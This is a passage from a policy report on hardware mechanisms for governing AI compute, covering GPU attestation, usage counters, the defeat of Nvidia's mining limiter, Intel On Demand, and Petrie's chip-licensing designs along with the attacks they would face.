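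The method is slower than it could be because software must copy the encrypted data through a shared area of memory. Blackwell's hardware can also encrypt the PCIe link directly, which avoids the copying, but the chips went on sale before software could use this feature. Gu and colleagues report that both generations still used the shared memory as of driver version 590, and that the first support for direct encryption entered Linux only in February 2026.

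NVLink encryption is more relevant to limits on clusters. On Hopper, eight chips can share one protected virtual machine, but the data they exchange over NVLink are unencrypted. Nvidia left out this encryption to improve performance, though it extended attestation to the switches that connect the chips. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic within a group of up to eight chips.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections could help verify which chips belong to a cluster and, if a rule required it, limit how many can work together. The firmware could create keys only for an approved group, so that a chip outside the group could not read the data it received. Blackwell can encrypt these connections, but its firmware does not restrict who may receive a key. The server's operator currently decides which chips to assign to a virtual machine, and the firmware would need to control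 that assignment instead. The operator could also avoid encryption altogether by leaving confidential mode off.

The limit of eight chips is another obstacle. A cluster of 100,000 chips would contain 12,500 such groups, which exchange data through network cards and switches. A mechanism that controlled only NVLink would not restrict those connections. Nvidia has a separate attestation scheme for its network cards, so a verifier could check their identity and firmware (NVIDIA, 2025). To limit cluster size, the cards would also need to refuse connections outside an approved group.

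### A counter that exists and a counter that its owner cannot falsify

Data-centre operators already measure how heavily their chips are used, mainly to find idle or poorly used hardware. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for its monitoring software, lists readings for the chip's arithmetic units, its memory, and its PCIe and NVLink traffic. The most useful reading for AI is tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units are busy. By default, the software takes a reading every second.

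RAND's 2024 analysis gave a longer list, which included counters for FLOP, instructions and power consumption, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But Nvidia's monitoring software reports activity as a percentage, and converting that to FLOP requires several more pieces of information.

The amount of work that a given level of tensor activity represents depends on the chip's clock speed. The H100 NVL runs at between 1,080 and 1,785 million cycles per second, so the same tensor activity can represent 65 percent more work at the highest speed than at the lowest. In an example in the manual, an A100 performed about 253 trillion operations per second while the software showed tensor activity of about 93 percent. Multiplying 93 percent by the A100's advertised peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, which is about 15 percent too high. A reduced clock speed during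 the test would explain the difference.

The type of number matters even more, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set of readings, available since Hopper, that divides tensor activity into integer, double-precision and half-precision work. The paper lists no separate reading for 8-bit floating-point numbers. A developer could therefore perform up to twice as many operations as a regulator would calculate from 16-bit speeds.

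Better formulas could correct most of these errors if the owner were honest, but a dishonest owner has much simpler ways to cheat. The readings are averages over short intervals, so software on the owner's server adds them up to get the total for a training run. An administrator can pause the collection there with a single command, which leaves the readings blank until he resumes it. Pausing collection for 12 hours a day would halve the recorded total of a steady training run. The owner could also leave the collection running and change the figures before sending them to the regulator.

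The chip could prevent this by adding up the work itself and signing the total with its attestation key. The total would have to survive restarts and be impossible for the owner to reset. Nvidia's current attestation report has no such total. It contains fingerprints of firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with fixed reference values. A total that grows with use can't have a fixed reference value, so Nvidia would need to add a new kind of entry.

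Confidential mode makes the problem harder because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the chip disables its performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what a customer's program is doing. A development mode leaves them on, but Nvidia intends it for improving software, not for protecting real data. A regulator who wants training to be both private and measurable would therefore need a counter that works in full confidential mode and reveals only a coarse total, such as operations per week. A firmware update might not be enough to provide one, because the hardware itself blocks the counters.

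Ansari considers existing counters the cheapest way to measure computation but also the weakest against an owner who cheats, because they were designed for debugging. He thinks they could be useful in near-term domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate. He rates on-chip metering in general as "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

The operator of an H100 NVL can lower its maximum power from 400 watts to 200 watts and make the setting persist through restarts. The chip can therefore already reduce its performance on command, which is part of what throttling requires. But the operator can raise the limit again just as easily, and a chip drawing 200 watts still does a lot of work. A licensing scheme would need a much lower limit that the operator could not change.

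### What each proposal would still need

| Part | What it does today | Proposals that could use it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Allows only firmware with Nvidia's signature | All four | Firmware that contains the restriction; protection against sophisticated physical attacks |
| Rollback protection | Keeps older firmware off the card | All four | Confirmed cover for firmware that arrives with the driver; a way to make owners update |
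| Key revocation | Withdraws a compromised signing key | All four | A way to reach chips whose owners refuse updates |
| Memory the owner cannot rewrite | Records the minimum firmware version | Offline licensing, compute caps | Known free space for used licences or running totals |
| Device key | Identifies one chip | All four | A register of who owns each chip |
| Attestation | Proves a chip's identity, firmware and settings | All four | Signed facts about the work, the location and the wider cluster |
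| Performance counters | Show recent activity in arithmetic units, memory and links | Offline licensing, compute caps, proofs of computation | A signed total that the owner cannot pause, reset or alter |
| Power limit | Lets the operator reduce the chip's power | Offline licensing, compute caps | A much lower limit under the control of a licence or cap |
| PCIe encryption | Protects data between the AI chip and main processor | Proofs of computation | A link between the protected data and a claim about the training run |
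| NVLink encryption (Blackwell) | Protects data within a group of up to eight chips | Interconnect limits, proofs of computation | Keys that only an approved group can obtain; similar control over the network |
| Confidential computing | Hides a customer's code and data from the operator | Proofs of computation | A way to reveal selected facts about the hidden work |

The claim that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary hardware is strongest for offline licensing. A simple version needs a signature check, a chip identity, protected memory and a rough measure of running time, and the H100 has at least some form of each. Nvidia would still have to write the firmware that connects them, and the public documents do not show whether the protected memory is large enough.

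A compute cap is further away, because it needs an accurate operation count that the chip's owner cannot change. Blackwell has encryption that is useful for interconnect limits, but only within small groups of chips. The chips can already supply part of a proof of computation by showing that a program ran in a genuine protected area, but they cannot show that the program was the training run a developer described.

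### Chips from other makers

A mechanism that worked on Nvidia's chips would not necessarily work on its competitors' chips. AMD's main processors can provide the protected virtual machine that Nvidia's confidential mode requires, but AMD's AI chips may not have the same security features as Nvidia's. Monitoring tools do exist for AMD's AI chips. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a guide to cluster-management software, lists one that collects readings through AMD's ROCm software alongside the Nvidia equivalent. Those readings would need the same protection from tampering by the chips' owner before a regulator could rely on them.

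Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs many of them in its own data centres. A regulator could not rely on Google to check itself there, so it would need an independent check of the firmware and the signing keys. Any hardware-enabled mechanism on Huawei's Ascend chips would depend on the Chinese government's consent.

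## Nvidia's mining limiter and Intel On Demand, two locks already sold

Chip makers have already sold processors that restrict how their owners can use them, for commercial reasons unrelated to AI policy. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that slowed down when used to mine cryptocurrency. Its customers had good reason to attack the restriction, and they defeated it completely in a little over 14 months. In 2023 Intel began selling server processors in which some functions stayed inactive until the buyer loaded a signed licence. Intel appears to have dropped the scheme after a poor reception, though customers had little reason to attack it.

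### A limit on one kind of work

At the time, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, called miners, for finding hashes that met the network's conditions. A miner's computer tried one number after another, computing a hash each time, and the number of attempts per second is called the hash rate. Graphics cards did this work well, so miners bought cards that Nvidia had made for games, which could cause or worsen shortages, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate* explains.

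Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a mining limit on the new RTX 3060 card and a separate line of products for professional miners. Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers, but the limit also divided the market between gamers and miners. O'Gara and colleagues think a chip maker might want to divide the market for AI in the same way, because some customers link large numbers of gaming cards for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

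The RTX 3060's driver cut the hash rate by about 50 percent when it detected "specific attributes of the Ethereum cryptocurrency mining algorithm", according to an Nvidia statement in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Announces GPUs Dedicated to Cryptomining, Limits ETH Mining Efficiency*. Nvidia did not say which attributes. Ethereum mining was easy to detect in one respect, because every miner had to run the same calculation or the network would reject the result. That calculation also read from memory in a heavy, distinctive pattern.

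The card would not work on Windows or Linux without the driver that contained the limit. Nvidia called the limiter "unhackable", and bit-tech's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate halved in launch driver* suggested that this claim might provoke attackers. A company spokesman said at the time that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware used a secure handshake to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

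Miners had a strong incentive to defeat the limiter. An unrestricted RTX 3080, a more powerful card to which Nvidia later extended the limiter, made about 98 million attempts per second, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. Halving that rate leaves about 49 million, so a miner with 1,000 limited cards would have gained as much from defeating the limiter as from buying another 1,000. Nvidia's mining products were a weak alternative. The smallest, the 30HX, made 26 million attempts per second and drew 125 watts. An unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti gaming card made 60 million and drew 120 watts, so even at half speed it would have mined slightly faster than the 30HX.

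### From release to full defeat

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | Nvidia releases the RTX 3060 with the limiter |
| March 2021 | Nvidia mistakenly publishes a test driver that removes the limit in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia announces the limiter for newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards |
| August 2021 | Mining software reaches about 70 percent of full speed on limited cards |
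| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash releases software that restores full speed on most limited cards |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |

Nvidia itself caused the March failure, less than three weeks after the release. The handshake did not prevent it, because the driver was genuine. A licensing scheme for AI chips would face the same danger, since a single signed firmware version that left out the licence check would unlock every chip able to install it. The maker could remove the file from its website but not from its customers' computers, and rollback protection would not affect owners who refused to install the corrected version.

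The early report *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* describes cards running well above the limit, but adds that the software appeared to be using Octopus, the algorithm of a different cryptocurrency. If so, the miners had found profitable work that the limiter was never designed to detect, and had not broken the limiter itself. Nvidia could have added detection of Octopus to a later driver, though according to the article, legal problems might have prevented this.

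When Nvidia extended the limiter to other models, it also applied it only to newly manufactured cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate", as Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reports. Nvidia had already promised that it was not slowing cards it had sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. Miners could therefore look for older cards, which parallels Rohlf's objection about AI chips without a mechanism.

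The limiter still had some effect for most of its useful life, since full speed returned only about four months before Ethereum stopped using mining. These dates do not show whether more cards reached gamers, because a miner might still profit at 50 or 70 percent of full speed. For AI chips, a 14-month delay could be valuable if the government had added the lock to chips it would have exported anyway. The delay would be much less valuable under RAND's proposed exchange, because the additional chips would keep working for years after the lock failed.

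### How a buyer unlocked an Intel processor

Intel had tried to sell locked functions before. In 2010 it offered an upgrade code that unlocked features already in the Pentium G6950, an inexpensive desktop processor. According to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*, the reaction was hostile and Intel soon withdrew the offer.

The later scheme, first called Software Defined Silicon and then Intel On Demand, was for companies that ran servers. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) reports that Intel tested it with some customers on two generations of Xeon server processors before the full launch with the fourth generation in January 2023. In an explanation reproduced by ServeTheHome, Intel said customers wanted to pay for computing as they needed it instead of buying everything upfront.

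Most of the locked functions were accelerators, circuits that take over specific jobs from the processor's main cores. They handled encryption and compression, moved data, distributed work between cores, and sped up database queries. Buyers could also unlock a 512-gigabyte protected area for confidential computing. On fifth-generation processors, the options included a feature for combining storage drives.

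Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* sets out the procedure for one of the company's servers:

1. The customer orders a function and receives an authorisation code by email.
2. An administrator reads the processor's unique number from the server.
3. The administrator enters the code, the processor number and the server's details on a Lenovo website, which generates an activation key.
4. The administrator downloads the key as a file and uploads it to the server's management controller, a small separate computer that looks after the machine.
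5. The administrator cuts the server's power and restores it, and the function becomes available.

As in offline licensing, the processor itself never has to contact Lenovo or Intel.

According to the Linux documentation *sysfs driver intel sdsi* (2022), the processor stores a certificate for the key that signs licences, then uses that certificate to check each licence file before changing its own settings. The H100 makes a similar check on its firmware at start-up. In the format Intel (2022) published, a licence contains its own identification number, the processor's number and a list of the functions to unlock. It also specifies whether the customer has bought them outright or will pay by use.

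These fields prevent simple forms of copying. A processor rejects a key that carries another processor's number or that it has already installed, as the error messages in Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* show. It also limits the number of failed attempts before someone must restart the machine. The field for that limit has three bits, so the limit cannot exceed seven.

Intel also built a signed usage record, which Nvidia's attestation reports lack. One counter records how long the processor has been powered on, in seconds by default, and others keep a running total for individual functions in the same unit. On processors with attestation enabled, the hardware can sign hashes of the stored licences and of the meter readings. A verifier who received the readings could check that they had not been changed in transit. A regulator could base licences on running time using such counters, but would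 need more than these counters to enforce a cap on FLOP.

The processor stores licences in memory that allows only a limited number of updates, which would cause trouble in a scheme for AI chips. It gives warnings at 50, 75 and 90 percent of the limit. The limit matters little to a customer who buys a function once, but an AI chip with weekly licences would need about 260 updates in five years.

The other problem is replacing failed processors. Lenovo's customers can enter the old and new processor numbers on the website and receive a key for the new one, but the published procedure has no step that switches off the function in the old one. A dishonest owner might therefore report a working processor as broken and end up with two unlocked ones. Lenovo would lose one licence fee, but a regulator using the same procedure might unknowingly authorise a second AI chip. The regulator could require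 the owner to return the broken chip, or could let its licence expire before issuing another.

### A poor reception and an unclear end

Buyers objected to paying for circuits already in processors they owned. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* compared the scheme to BMW's heated seats, which BMW installed in every car but activated only for drivers who paid. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* says the main complaint was a fear of paying twice, and doubts that the scheme ever became popular. Some suppliers did adopt it. Lenovo offered the upgrades on four server models in August 2023, according to Lenovo Press' *What's New* (2023), and an older Intel web page lists six participating companies, including HPE and Supermicro.

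Intel archived the public software project for On Demand on 10 November 2025 and removed many of the related web pages, Maruccia reports in *Intel has abandoned its controversial "On Demand" processor technology*. The newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature, according to Killian in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. But an Intel support page last reviewed on 9 February 2026 still lists On Demand accelerators for some fifth-generation processors. Intel therefore seems to have stopped developing On Demand without removing every reference to the older products, and it is unclear whether customers can still buy new keys for them.

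An owner who bought an On Demand function outright should be able to keep using it, because the licence is stored in the processor and needs no renewal. But an AI chip that needed a new licence every few months would stop or slow down if the licence provider closed. On Demand lasted less than three years from launch to the archiving of its software, so a government that required such licences would need to guarantee the licensing service for as long as the chips remained in use.

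### Recognising work and checking signatures

AI training would be harder for a limiter to detect than Ethereum mining was for Nvidia's. Ethereum fixed the calculation that miners had to run, but AI developers write their own training programs and can change them at any time. Training also uses the same matrix multiplications as running a finished model. A rule broad enough to catch every variation would probably also slow some permitted work.

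False alarms would be especially disruptive in a large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips checked its work once an hour and wrongly flagged permitted work once in a million checks, the cluster would average 2.4 false alarms a day, and each one could hold up the whole training run.

A licence check avoids this difficulty because the signature's validity does not depend on which program the chip is running. Petrie therefore expects offline licensing to need simpler changes than the mining limiter. However, the check cannot distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones, so whoever issues the licence must judge the intended use in advance and may be deceived.

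Intel On Demand shows that a chip maker can deliver signed licences through ordinary server suppliers and bind each one to a single processor. Rohlf cites Intel's commercial products as evidence that the basic idea is not new. Intel On Demand is much weaker evidence that such a lock would survive a serious attack. Killian hoped that someone would find a way to unlock the processors, which suggests that he knew of no successful attack. But Intel's customers were mostly businesses that could pay for the function, buy a processor with everything enabled, or manage without it. Few of them would have risked a dispute with their supplier to compress data faster.

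Defeating the lock on a smuggled AI chip would gain its owner far more than the doubled hash rate that attracted miners, because the whole chip might be useless without a licence. The attacker might also be a state, so the protection O'Gara and colleagues want might have to withstand state-level attacks, which neither product was designed to do.

Binding licences to individual processors stops an owner from copying one licence to 10,000 chips, but it does not protect against an attack that works on every chip. The software that defeated Nvidia's limiter was such an attack. It took its developers time and skill to create, but other miners only had to download it.

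## Offline licensing by firmware update

Petrie's 2024 design would use a firmware update to add a lock to AI chips that customers already own, whereas Nvidia's and Intel's locks were part of the product when sold. RAND had outlined a licensing scheme with a licence, a meter and throttling. Petrie worked out the simplest version that he thought a chip maker could deploy within a year. He wanted it to inconvenience approved owners as little as possible, and to use licences that would still work once better-protected hardware arrived. The design therefore only switches chips on and off, and leaves finer controls to later updates.

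### The licence and the four checks

A licence in this design is a small file with four parts:

- the device ID, which names the one chip that may use the licence
- the licence ID, a number that rises with each new licence for that chip
- the allowance, in clock cycles
- the regulator's signature over the other three parts

After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents without power. It accepts the licence only if four things are true:

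1. The device ID matches the chip's own.
2. The licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number. Petrie's example of an unreasonable one is a negative number, which careless software can misread as an enormous positive one.
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key, which the firmware contains.

If the chip finds no valid licence, it does not compute and requests one. Otherwise, it records the licence ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter. If it added the allowance first, an owner might use part of it, cut the power before the chip recorded the ID, and then use the same licence again. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence, so an owner who has stored several in advance can continue working.

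Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. Chips also tend to have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. On an H100 NVL running at 1.75 billion cycles per second, close to its top speed, the licence lasts about 571,000 seconds, or 6.6 days. At the chip's lowest listed speed, 1.08 billion cycles per second, it lasts 10.7 days. A regulator who measures licences in days would have to allow for this difference, although a slower chip also does less work per day.

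### Delivery to an isolated data centre

Some data centres keep their machines off the internet to protect the models on them. To license the chips in these machines, the owner collects their device IDs and sends them to the regulator by email or through a website. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves, it signs a licence for each chip and passes the files to the manufacturer, which distributes them through its existing servers. The owner downloads the files on a computer with internet access and carries them into the data centre on a memory stick. Even at a kilobyte each, licences for 100,000 chips would take up only 100 megabytes.

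After the owner submits the first list of device IDs, no data needs to leave the building unless the regulator wants information in return for renewing a license. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making renewal depend on reports of a chip's activity, location or compliance with other limits. The owner would then have to let files out of a network it had isolated to prevent leaks, and would want to inspect each one.

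### How many licences a chip can remember

A chip must keep a record of which licences it has used, even after a power cut. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the owner can copy its contents, use a licence, and then write the old copy back. Signing the record does not help, since the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie proposes recording used licences in spare fuses, as rollback protection does with firmware versions. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare.

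A fuse can change only once, so each licence must burn at least one new fuse, and 100 spare fuses allow at most 100 licences. In ordinary memory, 100 bits can count past 10^30 because they can change from 1 back to 0. For 100 licences to cover five years, or 1,826 days, each must last about 18 days. That is 2.8 × 10^15 cycles at 1.75 billion per second, nearly three times the figure in Petrie's example.

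The number of spare fuses therefore limits how far licensing can reduce a thief's gain. The last column below assumes that a thief steals 10,000 H100s with fresh licences and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Spare fuse bits | Length of each licence over five years | FLOP before the stolen chips halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 30 | 61 days | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 18 days | 6.3 × 10^24 |
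| 300 | 6 days | 2.1 × 10^24 |

In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance, so each restart begins a new licence and burns another fuse. If the owner restarted a chip once a month for maintenance, it would use two 18-day licences between restarts and run out of its 100 fuses after 50 months instead of 60. Month-long licences would use only 60 fuses in five years and leave 40 for unplanned restarts, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen chip. To keep its allowance through a power cut, the chip would need rewritable memory that nobody outside the chip could alter.

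Petrie also describes a version for chips with no suitable memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator, and the chip accepts only a signed reply to that request. The chip doesn't need to store a record of old licences, because an old reply contains the wrong number. This version could also keep a chip usable after its fuses had run out. But after every restart, an isolated data centre would have to carry requests out and replies back in while its chips stood idle.

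### Attacks on the design

Petrie worries most about attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. The easiest would be to keep running firmware from before the licensing update. Rollback protection prevents this once the owner has installed the update and raised the chip's version counter. The regulator could ask for an attestation report as evidence that the owner has done both, though the manufacturer might first have to add the counter's value to the report.

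Owners who have not installed the update need a reason to do so. Petrie suggests a legal requirement if possible. Otherwise, the manufacturer could make the update a condition of the warranty, or BIS could make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases. These incentives would work on a cloud company but not on a smuggler, who has no warranty and does not buy through lawful channels. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that data-centre chips already in circulation will keep running for a long transition period after any new requirement. A firmware update could shorten that period, but only for chips with lawful owners.

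Later versions of the licensing firmware could have flaws too, and rollback protection does not help until the owner installs the fix. Petrie therefore recommends thorough testing before each release, with independent auditors and attackers, since the manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers. He also proposes rewards for people who report flaws privately. If the manufacturer paid these rewards, it would have a financial reason to write secure firmware.

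An owner might also try to use one licence on thousands of chips. The device ID prevents this if the owner can't change it. A chip without a permanent ID could generate a random one and store it in protected memory. The owner would then have to break into that memory on every chip.

False meter readings are harder to rule out. An attacker with physical access might interfere with the wires that carry the clock signal. The firmware could take several readings and compare them, but a mismatch must have a penalty, or the attacker can keep trying. Petrie suggests cancelling the rest of the current licence, but honest owners would then lose licences to false alarms. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 27 licences a day and use up a fuse for each one.

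The firmware must also check the meter often enough. If it checked only between jobs, an owner could delay the check by submitting one extremely long job. Petrie would tie the check to operations that the chip performs frequently and that are hard to disable. He offers no specific defence for the halt, since that would depend on details of each chip that manufacturers do not publish. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who can keep the chip running after the meter reaches zero does not need to defeat the signature, the fuses or the meter.

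Finally, a lawful owner could save up licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. Petrie's licences contain no expiry date, so an unused one remains valid indefinitely. He proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving signed evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones. Nvidia's current attestation reports do not include this evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes an expiry date in its version of the licence. This would limit stockpiling, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back.

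Petrie accepts that a firmware scheme remains vulnerable to physical attacks but argues that these might need expensive equipment and be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. Unannounced inspections could check for tampering and missing chips, and the regulator could stop issuing licences for any chips that had disappeared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) likewise rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in resistance to tampering. The design is therefore much better suited to owners who accept inspections than to a military laboratory that does not.

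### Who holds the signing keys

*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) treats whoever holds the licence signing key as the governing authority, whatever the official arrangements are. The holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must act together. Any law that required licences to run chips, such as the bill planned in the United States, would have to choose a holder.

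Petrie would have a regulator decide who gets a licence, though he does not name one. The manufacturer would only distribute licences that the regulator has already signed. If the manufacturer made the decision, it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity over a refusal, and every refusal would cut off one of its own customers.

For an international agreement, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a treaty body as an alternative to a national regulator. It could renew licences automatically in normal times and refuse them if, say, a chip moved to a prohibited country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also allows the other party to the agreement to sign licences, so two rival states could license each other's chips. Each could then shut down the other's data centres, so neither is likely to accept this without strong safeguards.

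Even an allied buyer might distrust a key held by the US government. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. A licence reveals far less than access to calls would, but the chip's owner must still trust a government to hold the secret key.

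Sharing the key among several regulators would reduce this problem and make theft harder. Petrie mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of an approved group. With six regulators, four would have to sign, so a thief would need to steal four keys, and any three members could block a licence by refusing. In general, if t of n members must sign, a thief needs t keys to forge a licence, and n − t + 1 members can block one. Raising t makes forgery harder but lets a smaller group block a licence. The firmware could store all six public keys and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the regulators could use a threshold signature, a method in which any four members jointly produce one ordinary signature and nobody holds the whole private key.

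The rule also affects reliability. Suppose three regulators are each unreachable one day in 100, independently of one another. If all three must sign, the owner cannot get a licence on about three days in 100. If two are enough, this happens on about three days in 10,000.

Ansari found no prototype of such shared control and lists how to treat a signatory that does not respond as one of the unsolved problems. If silence counts as refusal, one slow signatory may hold up an application, but if it counts as approval, an attacker could get a licence by knocking a signatory's computers offline.

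Sharing the regulator's key still leaves the manufacturer's key as a single point of failure, because anyone who holds it can sign firmware that has no licence check. Petrie notes that an attacker might steal this key or persuade an employee to add a back door. Requiring a government's signature on firmware as well would not fully protect existing chips, because their permanent boot program would still accept the manufacturer's signature alone.

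If a thief stole the regulator's key instead, the manufacturer could release firmware with a new public key. Lawful owners would install it, but anyone with access to the stolen key could keep the old firmware and sign their own licences.

### What an outage would cost a lawful owner

A chip under this scheme stops unless somebody acts to keep it running. Petrie (2025), in a later paper, explains that licensing has to work this way because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place behind physical shielding. The drawback is that a failed server at the regulator's office has the same effect on the chip as a deliberate refusal.

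Spare licences protect the owner against such failures. With one unused 18-day licence on each chip, a data centre could keep running through any outage shorter than 18 days. However, an owner the regulator wanted to stop could also keep running for those 18 days, plus any time left on the current licence. Petrie leaves the number of spares to the regulator, who would have to weigh the burden on owners against the ability to halt chips in an emergency.

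A local power cut could use up the spare licences too. Each chip would lose its current allowance and start using its spare licence when the power returned. If the power failed again before the regulator issued replacements, the entire data centre would stop.

If an hour on one chip is worth $2 (a figure assumed for illustration), a data centre with 100,000 chips loses $4.8 million for every day it stands idle. A mistake about one chip would cost much less, because the operator could swap in another and resume training from the last saved copy of the model. The expensive mistakes would be about whole companies. If a regulator wrongly identified the data centre's owner as a front for a forbidden buyer and took 30 days to correct the error, the loss would be $144 million. The regulator could limit the loss by issuing short-term licences while it heard an appeal.

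Routine licence renewals could slow training in a large cluster. With 100,000 chips on 18-day licences and expiry times spread evenly, a licence would expire about every 16 seconds. In Petrie's control flow, the chip halts before it looks for the next licence. If each halt lasted one second and the other chips had to wait, the training run would lose about 6 percent of its time. The firmware could avoid this by loading the next licence early, or the operator could renew all the chips together during planned maintenance.

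Slowing a chip when its license runs out would be less disruptive than halting it. Ma and Forzani (2026) object in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that a full shutdown also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. With colleagues at Princeton, they simulated ways to slow an Nvidia A100 as it ran language models. Cutting the clock of the chip's internal network to one-eighth reduced performance by 87 percent while the model processed a prompt. Cutting the memory clock to one-eighth reduced performance by 68 percent while the model generated its answer. Chips already have circuits that adjust clock speeds, so firmware might be able to use this method without new hardware. But a thief would keep 13 percent of the performance in the first case and 32 percent in the second, and the simulation did not cover training.

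### What engineers have built since 2024

In April 2024, Petrie published a rough estimate that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought that, in the best case, the scheme could reach new and existing chips within 12 months, with better-protected hardware following in two to four years. He warned that these figures depended on chip details that manufacturers had not made public.

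No published account of a working version was known by late 2026, though a manufacturer might have tested one privately. In April 2026, Ansari rated licensing built on existing commercial security features as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. He thought a version able to resist attacks by a state would still need research. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani cited Petrie's design as one of several proposals and noted that mechanisms to enforce limits were still largely at the policy stage.

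The missed date is weak evidence against the design, because Petrie's forecast assumed a chip maker would do the work. Outside researchers cannot try the design on an H100 because the chip rejects any firmware without Nvidia's signature, but they can test parts of it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture.

El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, tested a related mechanism on a small board that ran a language model. A gate sits between the board's main processor and the circuit that performs matrix multiplication. A separate authority approves each job and gives it a rising sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, accepts only a number higher than the last, and marks the approval as used before it starts the work. In tests, the gate accepted all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or resent jobs. The check added about ten microseconds to the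 start of each job.

These results show that hardware can enforce single-use approvals quickly, but El-Hadedy left out the hardest parts of Petrie's problem. A reset erases the gate's record of past jobs, so a trusted party must control resets, whereas Petrie's fuses have to work even when the chip's owner controls the power. The gate and the authority also share one secret key, so anyone who extracted it from the gate could approve jobs. Public-key signatures avoid that weakness because the key inside the chip can only check licences. El-Hadedy also excluded physical attacks.

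Petrie's own later design addresses physical attacks by building licence checks into thousands of places on the chip, which no firmware update can do.

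## Licence checks built into thousands of places on a chip

In a firmware scheme, the whole chip depends on one licence check, so an attacker who gets past it can use the chip freely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes repeating the check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, built into each next-generation AI chip. Each block checks its own licences and performs a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as doing some of the additions or sending data left or right according to the first bit of an address. If a block stops, the chip produces wrong results.

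### How a security block works

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number of 128 bits. A small processor on the chip gathers the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key and confirms that the licence matches its number. It then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
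5. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block performs. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

The processor that gathers the numbers could be one that Nvidia's chips already contain. It needs less protection than the blocks, because an attacker who took it over could withhold licences but not forge them.

As in the firmware version for chips without suitable memory, an old licence fails because it was issued for an old number. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use about 36 trillion licences in five years if every block received two a day. Petrie estimates a chance of about 10^-25 that a new number matches the number for any of those licences. Even if all 10 billion blocks generated a new number every second, a match would take about 30 million years on average.

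An attacker would do better to make the random number generator repeat itself. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness so that the result stays unpredictable if one fails. He would also build some blocks that have no generator and instead count their licences by burning a fuse for each one. Five years of daily licences would take about 2,000 fuses per block. However, burning a fuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who cut off that supply might be able to reuse a licence.

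### Why the chip stops by default

An owner could block a stop order from reaching the chip, so Petrie uses a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

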